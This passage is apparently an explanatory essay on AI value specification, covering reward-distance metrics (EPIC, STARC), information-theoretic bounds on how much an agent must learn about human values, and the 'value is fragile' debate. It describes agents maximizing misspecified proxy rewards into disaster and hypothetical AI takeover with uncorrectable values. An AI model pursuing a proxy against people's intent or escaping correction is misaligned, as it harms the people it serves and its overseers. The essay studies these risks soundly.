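A less obvious difference of this kind arises when an agent earns rewards step by step. A reward function gives a number for each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Someone training a robot to reach a charging station might add a bonus for each step toward it and a charge for each step away. Potential shaping is the general form of this trick. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (its potential), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole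 path, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started, so its best behavior stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1). Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that any other kind of added term changes the best behavior for some reward function in some environment.

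### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes all of these differences. It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term goes down and −R(s, A, S′) goes up by the same amount, so the total doesn't move. The other two terms cancel changes in the potential of s′ and added constants.

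EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent reward functions are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71, and a function and its negative at 1. As the town would want, the minus-sign proxy is at the maximum distance, and the doubled one is at 0 because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation.

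It is still an average, though. In a one-off choice among the 1,000 plans, with every plan weighted equally, the proxy with one bad entry is at a distance of 0.06 and the noisy one is at 0.09, although the first does far more harm. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret that makes this dependence explicit:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K is large if the optimized agent makes some moves much more often than they appear in the sample. For a sample that covers all moves evenly, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With only 32 states, 4 actions and a γ of 0.95, the number multiplying ‖R‖₂ and the distance could reach about 1.3 million.

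To see how EPIC could fail, the researchers built a reward function called Mirage for a task in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. On moves sampled from random exploration, which rarely reaches the spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward function learned by regression. But agents trained on the learned function earned −5.47 on average, close to the −5.19 earned with the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage earned −30.4. When the researchers combined random exploration with an expert's moves, the sample included the spot, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

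*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC samples so widely that it evaluates learned reward functions outside their training distribution, where their outputs are inaccurate.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues' STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances that take the environment into account. Like EPIC, they ignore differences in shaping and scale. They also ignore how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes if the expected reward is the same. For example, if an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 6 lead to the same choices as rewards of 5 and 5. Recognizing this requires knowing the probabilities, or at least being able to sample from the environment. Two reward functions are at STARC distance zero exactly when they rank all policies (complete rules for how to act) in the same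 order.

The main theorems concern regret. Write J(π) for the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and d for the STARC distance between the true reward function and the proxy. Whenever the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ c × (max J − min J) × d.

The loss from switching to π₂ is thus at most a constant times d, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best policies. The second theorem shows that for some such pair the loss is at least another constant times d. These constants depend on the environment and the chosen metric, but not on the two reward functions. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. This is consistent with the point about arbitrary environments, because STARC fixes the environment first.

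"Worst-case regret" here covers every switch to an option that the proxy ranks higher, not only the choice of its top-ranked option. In the earlier choice among housing, a park and a parking lot, Proxy C ranked the parking lot above the park, so it has a positive STARC distance even though the agent maximizing it built the housing. A large STARC distance means that some harmful change would raise the proxy's score, but maximizing the proxy may still go well.

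EPIC has neither property. Its bound compares the loss with the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total. In that case, an agent could lose nearly everything there was to gain and still be within the bound. Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the regret of optimal policies, while a STARC metric that used the same kind of norm had a correlation of 0.856. The results depended heavily on the choice of norm, and one variant that kept EPIC's standard form but used different norms had a correlation of only 0.052.

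The theorems guarantee that the constants exist, but not that they are small. In the one-off choice among plans, EPIC's formula gives a STARC metric, so the proxy with one bad entry is again at a distance of 0.06. With a million plans and one bad entry, the distance is about 0.002, and a maximizer still loses everything. To keep the same limit on regret, a tolerance stated as this kind of distance has to get stricter as the number of options grows.

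## How many bits a good-enough decision needs

A designer who cares about regret can use regret itself as the distortion measure, instead of tightening some other distance until it guarantees low regret. The agent then needs only an action that the town would accept, not an approximate copy of the town's value function, because the same action may be acceptable under many different value functions.

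### Describing an action instead of a value function

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, defined a rate-distortion function of this kind for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of actions without knowing how rewarding each one is. Write θ for everything the agent doesn't know and A* for the action that is really best. The agent may aim instead for a satisficing action Ã, meaning one that is good enough. Then

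R(D) = min I(Ã; θ), subject to the average regret of Ã being at most D.

This is the earlier definition with an action in place of the proxy. I(Ã; θ) is the number of bits the agent must learn about θ to pick out Ã.

Specifying a good-enough action never takes more bits than specifying the best one. The best action has zero regret, so it meets any limit D and can always serve as Ã. R(D) is therefore at most the entropy of A*, which is at most log₂ of the number of actions. An agent choosing among 20 actions needs at most about 4.3 bits, even if a full description of θ would be infinitely long.

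Suppose there are K actions, and each one's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Picking out the best takes log₂ K bits, or about 20 for a million actions and 30 for a billion. Now let the agent settle for the first action on the list whose reward is within ε of the best. As K grows, the bits this takes approach

[−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] / ε,

which doesn't depend on K. It comes to 4.7 bits for an ε of 0.1 and 8.1 bits for 0.01. An agent that simply tries the actions in order can expect to find an acceptable one in about 1/ε attempts.

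The bit count is low because about a tenth of all actions are within 0.1 of the best. If only one action in a billion were acceptable, the same formula would give about 31 bits. People who think value is fragile believe that only a tiny fraction of possible futures are acceptable, so they should expect a higher figure like this one.

### Target actions and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In Russo and Van Roy's method, the designer specifies the satisficing action by hand, and a hand-picked action may take more bits than necessary. Arumugam and Van Roy had the agent compute it instead. Their "target action" is the one that makes the best trade between bits and distortion, and the agent recomputes it as it learns. The designer sets only a number β, which is how many bits it is worth spending to avoid one unit of distortion. The agent then minimizes

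I(Ã; θ) + β × (average distortion).

Each value of β corresponds to one point on the rate-distortion curve. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) explain in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* that β is the steepness of the curve at that point.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972, finds the minimum. It starts with a table of probabilities p(a|θ), the chance of taking action a when the truth is θ, and repeats two steps:

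1. Average the table over all the possible θ, weighted by how likely they are, to get each action's overall probability q(a).
2. Set each p(a|θ) in proportion to q(a) × 2^(−β × d(a, θ)), where d is the distortion, and rescale so that the probabilities for each θ add up to one.

The factor q(a) favors actions that do well under many different possibilities. Say the town is equally likely to hold either of two value functions, with these regrets:

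| | Town wants housing most | Town wants a library most |
|---|---|---|
| Build housing | 0 | 10 |
| Build a library | 10 | 0 |
| Build a park | 2 | 2 |

If every probability starts at one third and β is 0.3 bits per point of regret, the park's overall probability is 37 percent after one round and 41 percent after two, and it keeps rising toward 100. The agent ends up building the park whatever the town wants, which takes zero bits and leaves 2 points of regret. If β is 1 instead, the park's probability falls to 20 percent, then 11, then toward zero, and the agent uses almost exactly one bit to find out which building the town wants.

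Arumugam and Van Roy define R(D) with plain regret, as in this example, but their algorithm uses squared regret, which counts large losses more heavily. They tested it on bandits with many independent actions. With a very small β the agent chose almost at random, and with a very large β it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that takes each action with the probability that it is the best. With some values in between, the agent found the best action sooner than Thompson sampling did. Their explanation is that a tolerance smaller than the gap between the best action and the runner-up still leads the agent to the best action, but with a target that takes fewer bits to learn.

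### From unknown environments to unknown values

These papers are about agents that don't know their environment. In Russo and Van Roy's model, the agent knows how much each outcome is worth but not which outcomes its actions will bring. Applying the results to human values requires reinterpreting θ as the true value function. The definition of R(D) carries over unchanged because it depends only on the regret of each action under each possible θ, not on why θ is unknown.

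The learning part carries over less well, because a bandit agent sees the reward after it tries an action. An agent that is unsure what people want can see what happened but not how good it was, so it has to get evidence about that from people.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, model an agent that doesn't know how likely each action is to produce a certain outcome or how much a person would like that outcome. The agent never observes its reward, and it loses one point each time it asks the person a question. Learning both unknowns exactly would take infinitely many bits. They prove that the agent's total losses grow in proportion to time if it keeps asking at regular intervals forever. The same happens if it asks for a fixed period and then stops, because it may have settled permanently on the wrong action. Their preferred method weighs what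 the agent loses at each step against the information it gains, and its total losses grow more slowly than time.

Russo and Van Roy illustrate R(D) with a military outpost that reports to a command center. The outpost has weather readings and full transcripts of enemy messages, but it needs to send only what would change the orders enough to matter. If people are the outpost and the agent is the command center, R(D) is the least information that people must convey about their values. But a low R(D) doesn't mean that the necessary bits are easy to get. Russo and Van Roy point out that every bit takes the same effort to send, while some bits may be far harder than others for a learner to acquire.

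### A thousand possible value functions

Suppose the designers think people hold one of 1,000 value functions, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Now suppose the value functions divide into ten groups of 100, and each group has its own action that keeps regret within the tolerance for every function in the group. The designers only have to tell the agent which group contains the true function, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Identifying the true function within its group would take another 6.6 bits, but the agent can keep regret within the tolerance without them.

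If the groups are uneven, the average is lower still. When one action suits 910 of the functions and nine others suit ten each, a good code needs only about 0.7 bits on average. (As before, reaching such a figure requires encoding many cases together.)

But if each value function accepts only its own action, the agent has to know exactly which function is true, so the count goes back up to 10 bits. The count changes because the sets of acceptable actions overlap by different amounts, while the number of possible value functions and the tolerance are the same in every version of the example.

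Engineers design codes of this kind for simpler problems. *Decision-Oriented Communications* (2019), a paper on energy-efficient resource allocation, maps the parameters of a utility function to one of M decisions instead of approximating them. The method alternates between assigning each set of parameters to the decision that works best for it and choosing the best decision for each resulting group.

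For the case without overlap, Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proves a lower limit on how badly an agent must do. Cao treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity: people compress their values into judgments, and then express those judgments as feedback. There are M equally likely value functions, each with an action whose loss is at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Any action that doesn't match the true function loses at least ε + Δ. If the feedback carries C bits about the values, then

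average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M].

With 1,000 value functions, an ε of 0, a Δ of 1 and 4 bits of feedback, the agent loses at least half of the value at stake on average. If ten actions covered all the cases, 4 bits would be more than enough.

Cao concludes that an agent can't get past this limit by collecting more labels if the channel's capacity stays fixed. That conclusion assumes the agent acts on one piece of feedback from the channel. If people's values stay the same and different questions reveal different parts of them, the agent can gain more bits over many answers.

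### Spending bits where the stakes are high

Many choices, such as how much housing to build, are matters of degree, and being slightly off does a little harm. Suppose a plan for the town has four features, each with an ideal level that the agent doesn't know. The loss on each feature is the squared distance from its ideal level, multiplied by a number that represents the stakes. The agent's uncertainty about each ideal level follows a bell curve, and the four levels are independent.

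Without a message, the agent would aim for its best guess on every feature. Its expected loss on each feature would be the variance of its uncertainty times the stakes. This product, the stakes-weighted variance, determines how many bits the feature should get.

| Feature | Variance | Stakes | Product | Bits | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of housing | 16 | 4 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
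| Amount of green space | 16 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Height of the lampposts | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shade of the benches | 16 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The allocation in the table comes from reverse water-filling, a standard result in information theory. The designers choose a cut-off, here 1. A feature whose product is at or below the cut-off gets no bits. Any other feature gets ½ log₂(product/cut-off) bits, just enough to bring its expected loss down to the cut-off.

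This works because each bit cuts a feature's expected loss to a quarter, so the next bit reduces the total most when it goes to the feature with the largest remaining loss. Three bits reduce the loss on housing from 64 to 16, then 4, then 1, and two bits reduce the loss on green space from 16 to 4, then 1. Together, the five bits reduce the total expected loss from 81.25 to 3.25. Dividing them equally among the four features would leave a loss of about 14.4.

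Changing the tolerance moves the cut-off. A cut-off of 4 needs 3 bits and leaves a loss of 9.25. A cut-off of ¼ needs 8 bits, one of them for the lampposts, and leaves a loss of 1. Economists use the same calculation to model people with limited attention, who concentrate on a few considerations and ignore the rest.

The stakes in this example correspond to the steepness in Wentworth's picture of true value around the best state. Wentworth's suggestion was to approximate the true value function U near that state, w*, by a quadratic:

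U(w) ≈ U(w*) − ½ Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here i runs over independent directions in which the world could change, and λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, so the stakes are λᵢ/2. Reverse water-filling adds the agent's uncertainty to this model. The agent knows as little about the benches as about housing, but the benches get no bits because their curvature is so low. A direction with very high curvature also needs no bits if the agent already knows the right level.

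Wentworth said that this toy model has a very long list of problems. One is that a quadratic describes U only near the best state. In the earlier example of docking a boat, the value is flat at the right spot, so the curvature is zero and the formula would assign no bits to the position, even though an agent that missed by three meters would lose everything.

The designers also have to know the stakes. Suppose they thought the fourth feature was as trivial as the shade of the benches, but its true stakes were 1,000 times higher. They would still give the agent no bits about it, and the expected loss would be 250 instead of ¼. Yudkowsky's example of a future without consciousness is an extreme case of this mistake, since nobody listed the feature at all.

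### One description for many decisions

The limit of log₂(n) bits for n actions applies to a single choice from a known menu. A value specification usually has to guide many choices, including some that nobody foresaw. An agent that faces 1,000 unrelated decisions, at 3.3 bits each, would need about 3,300 bits. An exact description of the values might then be shorter.

The total stays low if the decisions all depend on the same few facts about people. A theorem in Russo and Van Roy covers values that consist of p weights, where a plan's value is the weighted sum of its features. The agent adds random noise to the true weights and then picks the plan that looks best under the noisy ones. Noisy weights carry only a limited number of bits about the true weights. If the noise is just large enough to use up the tolerated regret D, this gives

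R(D) ≤ (p/2) × log₂(1 + T/D²),

where T grows with the agent's initial uncertainty and with how extreme the available plans can be.

In this example, there are again ten weights, each with a standard deviation of 16 points, but now they are centered on zero. A plan is any list of ten feature levels whose squares add up to at most 1. T is then 10 × 16², or 2,560, and the best possible plan is typically worth about 50 points. If the designers accept an average loss of 5 points, a tenth of that value, the formula gives about 33 bits. The formula doesn't depend on the number of plans, so the answer is the same for a thousand plans as for infinitely many.

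The proof also works for any menu of such plans, so an agent can reuse one set of noisy weights for many decisions and lose at most 5 points on average in each. But the number of bits grows in proportion to p, which is large if Arbital's claim about the complexity of value is right.

### Agreement among people and AI systems

The discussion so far has assumed one value function and one agent. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much N agents, some human and some artificial, must communicate to approximately agree on M objectives. Each objective scores every state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents approximately agree when, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by at most ε.

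Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tolerance matters much less, since halving ε from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 adds only about 10 percent. The lower bound also grows with the number of possible states when agents communicate in a more restricted way, where each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first reach shared starting beliefs. With a million states and noticeably different starting beliefs, the part that depends on the number of states would be much larger than the part that depends on ε, so relaxing the tolerance would barely lower the bound.

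Most of the model's assumptions favor agreement. The set of states is finite, and the agents are fully rational and know what information each of the others can distinguish, but they may start with different beliefs about how likely each state is. Nayebi argues that because agreement takes substantial resources even under these conditions, encoding "all human values" is intractable, and people should settle on a short list of objectives.

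The theorem supports that conclusion less than it might seem to. It proves that *some* objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but doesn't show that people's actual values are among those objectives. It also leaves out the constant of proportionality, so it gives no figure in bits.

An agent can also choose with low regret without agreeing with a person about every option. Suppose that each objective scores one of the agent's options. Once the agent's expectation for every option is within ε of a person's, the 2ε bound applies, so the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best option by that person's estimates. But reaching agreement on all M options can take bits in proportion to M, while naming a single acceptable option never takes more than log₂ M bits, rounded up. With 1,000 options, an agent could learn which one to take from a 10-bit message and still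 disagree with the person about the other 999.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* arrives at its fixed minimum in another way. An agent with little memory can't tell all histories of events apart, so it lumps many of them together. In one small test environment, an agent with 16 units of memory distinguishes 781 classes of histories, and an agent with one unit distinguishes 289. To convey what it intends at each step, the more capable agent has to make up for the distinctions that the other one lacks, which takes

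log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.4 bits per step.

In the experiments, distortion fell quickly once the rate passed roughly this point. The distortion measure adds up differences in the two agents' beliefs, actions and expected rewards. Relaxing the tolerance doesn't lower the minimum as long as the tolerance stays below the smallest such difference that the weaker agent overlooks.

The formula for the minimum assumes that both agents see the same history and that all classes come up equally often. When the more capable agent followed a structured policy instead of a random one, the required rate was up to 19 times lower. The additional log(1/ε) term for accuracy requires stronger assumptions, including that each step is independent of earlier ones.

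In the theorem, the AI is the sender and the human is the receiver, because the AI makes finer distinctions. The minimum is the number of bits a person needs to follow what the AI intends. The paper also applies this minimum to human feedback, where the person is the sender, but an AI that already makes every distinction a person makes might need far fewer bits to learn what that person wants.

### Bits per voter

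When many people have a stake in a decision, the agent needs to know how strongly each of them feels. Research on voting has measured how many bits it takes to convey this. In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff assume that each voter assigns m alternatives values that add up to 1. The best alternative is the one with the highest total value over all voters. Distortion, d, is the worst-case ratio of the best alternative's total value to the winner's. A perfect rule has a d of 1, while a d of 2 means that the winner always has at least half the total value of the best alternative.

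Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives and each voter names a favorite, which takes 10 bits. The winner might be the favorite of only one voter in 1,000. Each of those voters might value it at barely more than 1/1,000, and everyone else might value it at zero. Nearly all the other voters could have the same second choice and value it at almost ½. That alternative would then have roughly 500,000 times the winner's total value. So although 10 bits were enough to name the exact best action for one person, collecting 10 bits from every voter can lead to a terrible choice for the group.

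Mandal and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of bits needed from each voter is proportional to m/d if the rule uses a fixed question and to m/d³ if it uses a randomly chosen one. Doubling the acceptable ratio d therefore cuts the bits to about half in the first case and about an eighth in the second.

The choice of question also matters. Ranking all 1,000 alternatives takes about 8,500 bits, yet the worst-case ratio still grows with the square root of the number of alternatives, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to the next. When there are enough alternatives, asking voters for rough values of their favorites can keep the ratio below a fixed constant with fewer bits than a full ranking.

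These results assume that every voter gets the same question. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if voters can get different questions, about log₂ m bits from each are enough for a constant ratio.

*Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) gives a lower bound on the total number of bits that voters must provide. In its model, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a smaller total distance from the voters to the winner is better. For any α of at least 3, a deterministic procedure that keeps this total within a factor α of the lowest possible needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits from n voters. With a million voters, that is 500,000 bits for an α of 3 and 200,000 for an α of 9. A procedure that gathered fewer could end without any information from most voters about the two leading candidates, and those voters might all prefer the one who lost.

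Randomness can remove this dependence on the number of voters, at least in the model where each voter's values add up to 1. Mandal and colleagues describe a result for that model in which randomized questions achieve a constant ratio with a total number of bits that doesn't grow with the number of voters. Similarly, an opinion poll of a given size works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

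## The claim that value is fragile

An agent needs few bits of information about human values when the same action is acceptable under many different value functions. People who think value is fragile expect almost no such overlap between value functions in the long-term future. The claim comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals." Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

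Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but he thinks we get that galaxy only if the future inherits human values. If that inheritance fails, he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

### Three minds with one thing missing

The essay describes three hypothetical minds that each have nearly all of human values. One lacks only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.

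Another hypothetical mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things.

The remaining mind values everything that people value except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because he is still confused about consciousness.

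Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value," but that more than one possible blow would, meaning that human values have at least two components whose loss would make the future worthless even if everything else survived. He doesn't estimate how many such components there are, and his cases don't involve small errors in a component that is still present.

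Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only to a mind that dislikes it, so intelligence alone would not lead a mind to avoid it. An agent choosing among experiences gains by trying new ones as long as they might beat the best so far. After enough searching, it does better to repeat the best one. Humans get bored and keep wanting novelty for its own sake, which he considers a quirk of how people evolved. A mind without boredom would also have no reason to add it, since it would judge the change by the values it already had.

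One commenter on the essay objected that lost components can be recovered. The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, but someone who lost them all could build a new function knowing only that the aim was to win. Another commenter replied that people care about the parts themselves. Both have a point, because a capable agent will rediscover a missing component that is useful for something it still wants, so only a component that people want for its own sake can disappear for good.

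People also disagree about whether the three futures are worthless. Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of blissful feelings with no contact with reality. They might consider the loss of boredom a small distortion.

### Nine digits out of ten

Yudkowsky restated the thesis in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Getting a goal system 90 percent right, he wrote, doesn't give you 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number right doesn't connect you to somebody 90 percent similar to him.

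The phone number comparison assumes a distortion measure that is zero for the right number and one for every other number. If all ten-digit numbers are equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or 33.2 bits. Nine correct digits provide 29.9 of those bits, but if the tenth is wrong, the call doesn't reach the intended person.

Accepting some failures doesn't save much. For N equally likely numbers and a failure rate of D,

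R(D) = log₂ N − H(D) − D log₂(N − 1),

where H(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. If the caller accepts a 10 percent chance of total failure, this gives 33.2 − 0.5 − 3.3 = 29.4 bits.

That is slightly less information than nine digits carry, yet it gets the caller through nine times in ten, whereas someone who has nine digits and guesses the last gets through one time in ten. To see why, imagine copying ten friends' numbers with room for only 90 digits. If you drop the last digit of every number and guess it, you reach about one friend, but if you leave out one friend's number, you can reach the other nine. The formula's answer is slightly below nine digits per number because the best code also involves choosing which calls fail.

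A commenter argued against Yudkowsky that human values are more like a phone book than a phone number. Losing one digit ruins a phone number, but losing one number leaves a phone book 90 percent intact. The commenter's reason was that people lose interest in fishing or snorkeling and remain almost the same people.

Now suppose the ten digits record a measurement on a scale from 0 to 10 billion, and the recipient needs it to within 1 percent of the range. Fifty intervals, each 2 percent wide, cover the scale, so log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, are enough. Which digit is missing also matters, as it did in *On the digit game*. The table assumes that the recipient guesses missing digits.

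| Digits received | Bits | Chance of reaching the right phone | Largest error as a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 33.2 | 100% | none |
| All but the last | 29.9 | 10% | less than a billionth of the range |
| All but the first | 29.9 | 10% | 90% of the range |
| Only the first two | 6.6 | 1 in 100 million | 1% of the range |

The claim that value is fragile concerns the shape of the distortion measure, which is how bad the result is for a given error in the description of human values. Two people could agree on how many bits an exact description takes and still disagree about fragility, because one thinks a small error would make the description useless, like a wrong digit in a phone number, and the other thinks it would matter little, like a small error in a measurement.

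The phone number analogy also overstates Yudkowsky's 2009 claim. Every digit of a phone number is critical, but he said that only some components of value are. If two components out of ten are critical, deleting a component at random has a one in five chance of destroying all value. If two out of a thousand are critical, the chance is one in 500. Designers who knew which components were critical could also describe those first.

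MIRI compares building a safe AI to clearing a threshold, not to making a series of 10 percent improvements. But in the same document, it is more tolerant of some errors. Under "indirect normativity," an AI works out what to do by modeling how people make decisions and idealizing that process, instead of following its programmers' list of good ideas. If two projects both did this correctly and one had researchers who were 20 percent kinder, MIRI would still hope for results of about equal value. So in MIRI's view, small differences in the designers' intentions may do little harm if the method for working out values is right.

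### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that slightly wrong values would be disastrous may mean that the values are missing a component, that they give a component the wrong weight, that extreme optimization turns small differences into large ones, or that similar minds diverge as they reflect. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Yudkowsky changed his boredom example from a missing component to a wrong weight. In 2009 he described a mind with no boredom. In 2013 he described an alien species that shared almost all human values but had a much lower setting for boredom, and so might spend most of its computing power on a single experience. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky making a more general claim, that as someone mutates an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly."

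An error in a weight may have to be large before it does this kind of harm. Suppose the best single experience scores 10, a varied life scores 8, and people subtract 10 for endless repetition. They rate the repeated experience at 0 and choose the varied life. An agent that subtracts only 3 rates the repeated experience at 7, so it still chooses the varied life. It chooses repetition, which people rate at 0, only if its penalty falls below 2, an error of more than 80 percent.

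An error about what counts as repetition is more dangerous. The aliens in MIRI's example replay their experience with "slightly different pixel colors." An agent with exactly the human penalty for repetition would do the same if it counted each new color as a new experience. It would subtract nothing for repetition and score the loop at 10, although people would score it at 0. This seemingly small mistake in a definition would overrate an available outcome by as much as the scale allows.

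Extreme optimization makes an agent more likely to find such outcomes. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart," a version of Goodhart's law about extreme cases. A proxy may correlate well with true value among familiar outcomes, but an agent that searches much harder considers a far larger set of outcomes, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the highest possible proxy score is no evidence of true value, and we should expect the chosen outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to most people.

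Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's illustration of two train lines in the San Francisco area that share a route for several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. He adds that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the proxy and true value diverge.

In a separate 2024 essay on value fragility, Carlsmith gives cases where an outcome can be acceptable to an agent even though it wasn't chosen mainly to satisfy that agent's values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist is fully satisfied by another that maximizes paperclips. Someone who mainly wants the universe to contain no suffering may be content with a random arrangement of matter. And an agent that gives even a little weight to another agent's values may leave that agent fairly well off.

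He also asks how extreme the optimization has to be. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people value, but a paperclip maximizer's goal is far from human values. It is less clear how much optimization it would take for an AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty to behave very differently from one with the right concepts.

An agent may revise its values as it reflects on them, so two agents that start with slightly different attitudes might end up with the same values or with different ones. Carlsmith points out that whether they converge is independent of whether value is fragile. If a wide range of starting points led to the same values, a designer could make many small mistakes at the start without making the outcome worse, even if value were fragile. If reflection led to different values, the result could still be fine as long as those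 values led to similar futures. The worry arises when reflection diverges and value is also fragile, and it would apply to differences between people as well.

Carlsmith also considers a world with many powerful agents. Agents with slightly wrong values might bargain until they acted like a single agent, or divide up the universe and each optimize their own share. Either way, someone whose values differed from all of theirs might do no better than under one agent. Many people feel that a balance of power would help, but Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a very strong explanation of why.

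### The argument step by step

The case for expecting a ruinous future from a near miss needs roughly five premises:

1. The future will contain much of what people value only if something powerful aims for it.
2. Human values have components whose loss would by itself make the future nearly worthless.
3. The values an AI ends up with will get at least one of those components badly wrong.
4. The AI will optimize hard enough to bring about an outcome where that mistake decides the result.
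5. Nobody will correct the mistake in time.

*Value is Fragile* argues mainly for the first two premises. Valuable things don't appear by themselves, and a paperclip maximizer chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. Alex Turner adds that a decent future takes resources, which agents with most other goals would use for something else. The second premise is based on the three imagined minds, so people who disagree about the futures those minds would create will also disagree about the premise.

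The three cases assume the third premise, because Yudkowsky stipulates that a component is missing. He argues for that premise in an earlier essay, *Magical Categories* (2008), about training a program to recognize smiles from labeled photographs. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, each black or white, takes 65,536 bits, none of which records whether it is a smile. An enormous number of different concepts of a smile fit all the training photographs but disagree about other photographs.

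There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible photographs of this kind. A concept divides all of them into smiles and non-smiles, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each new labeled photograph rules out half of the remaining concepts, so even a billion photographs would leave 2 raised to the power (2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 1 billion) concepts.

The counting argument proves that the examples alone don't determine the concept, but a learning system may still pick a good one, because such systems favor some concepts over others. The same argument applies to faces, which machines have learned to draw well.

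### Grace's objection

Katja Grace's 2019 essay disputes the third and fifth premises. Her comparison between values and faces, described earlier, addresses the third premise. She doubts that a system learning from data would leave out a whole component.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), argued that Yudkowsky had shown that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero," which is an odd meaning for "fragile" and implies little about smaller changes. By that standard, human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But face-generating programs almost never leave out the nose. Grace had once seen one produce a face made of neon green goo, and guessed that developers could make such failures very rare. Someone listing human values from memory can forget boredom, just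 as a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. She suspected that writing values down had seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

Grace uses d for the distance between human values and the values an AI learns. If safety doesn't require d to be zero, the question is whether d will be small enough, and Grace says nobody knows how small that is. Giving the AI more examples to learn from makes d smaller.

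She also asks for an example of a value function that is close enough to human values for an AI to learn it from plenty of data, yet disastrous to pursue. She considers a slightly different concept of justice and a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy, and neither seems obviously ruinous to her.

Her 2019 objection to the fifth premise was that the argument assumes an AI suddenly takes over with its values fixed forever. If AI systems instead gradually become part of society, people can keep modifying and replacing them. The outcome then depends on how quickly people correct bad values compared with how quickly AI systems gain influence. Society already contains many people, companies and political processes whose aims differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure keep many of them in check. Grace calls this "pretty alarming", but doesn't think it's obvious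 that imperfect AI would make it worse.

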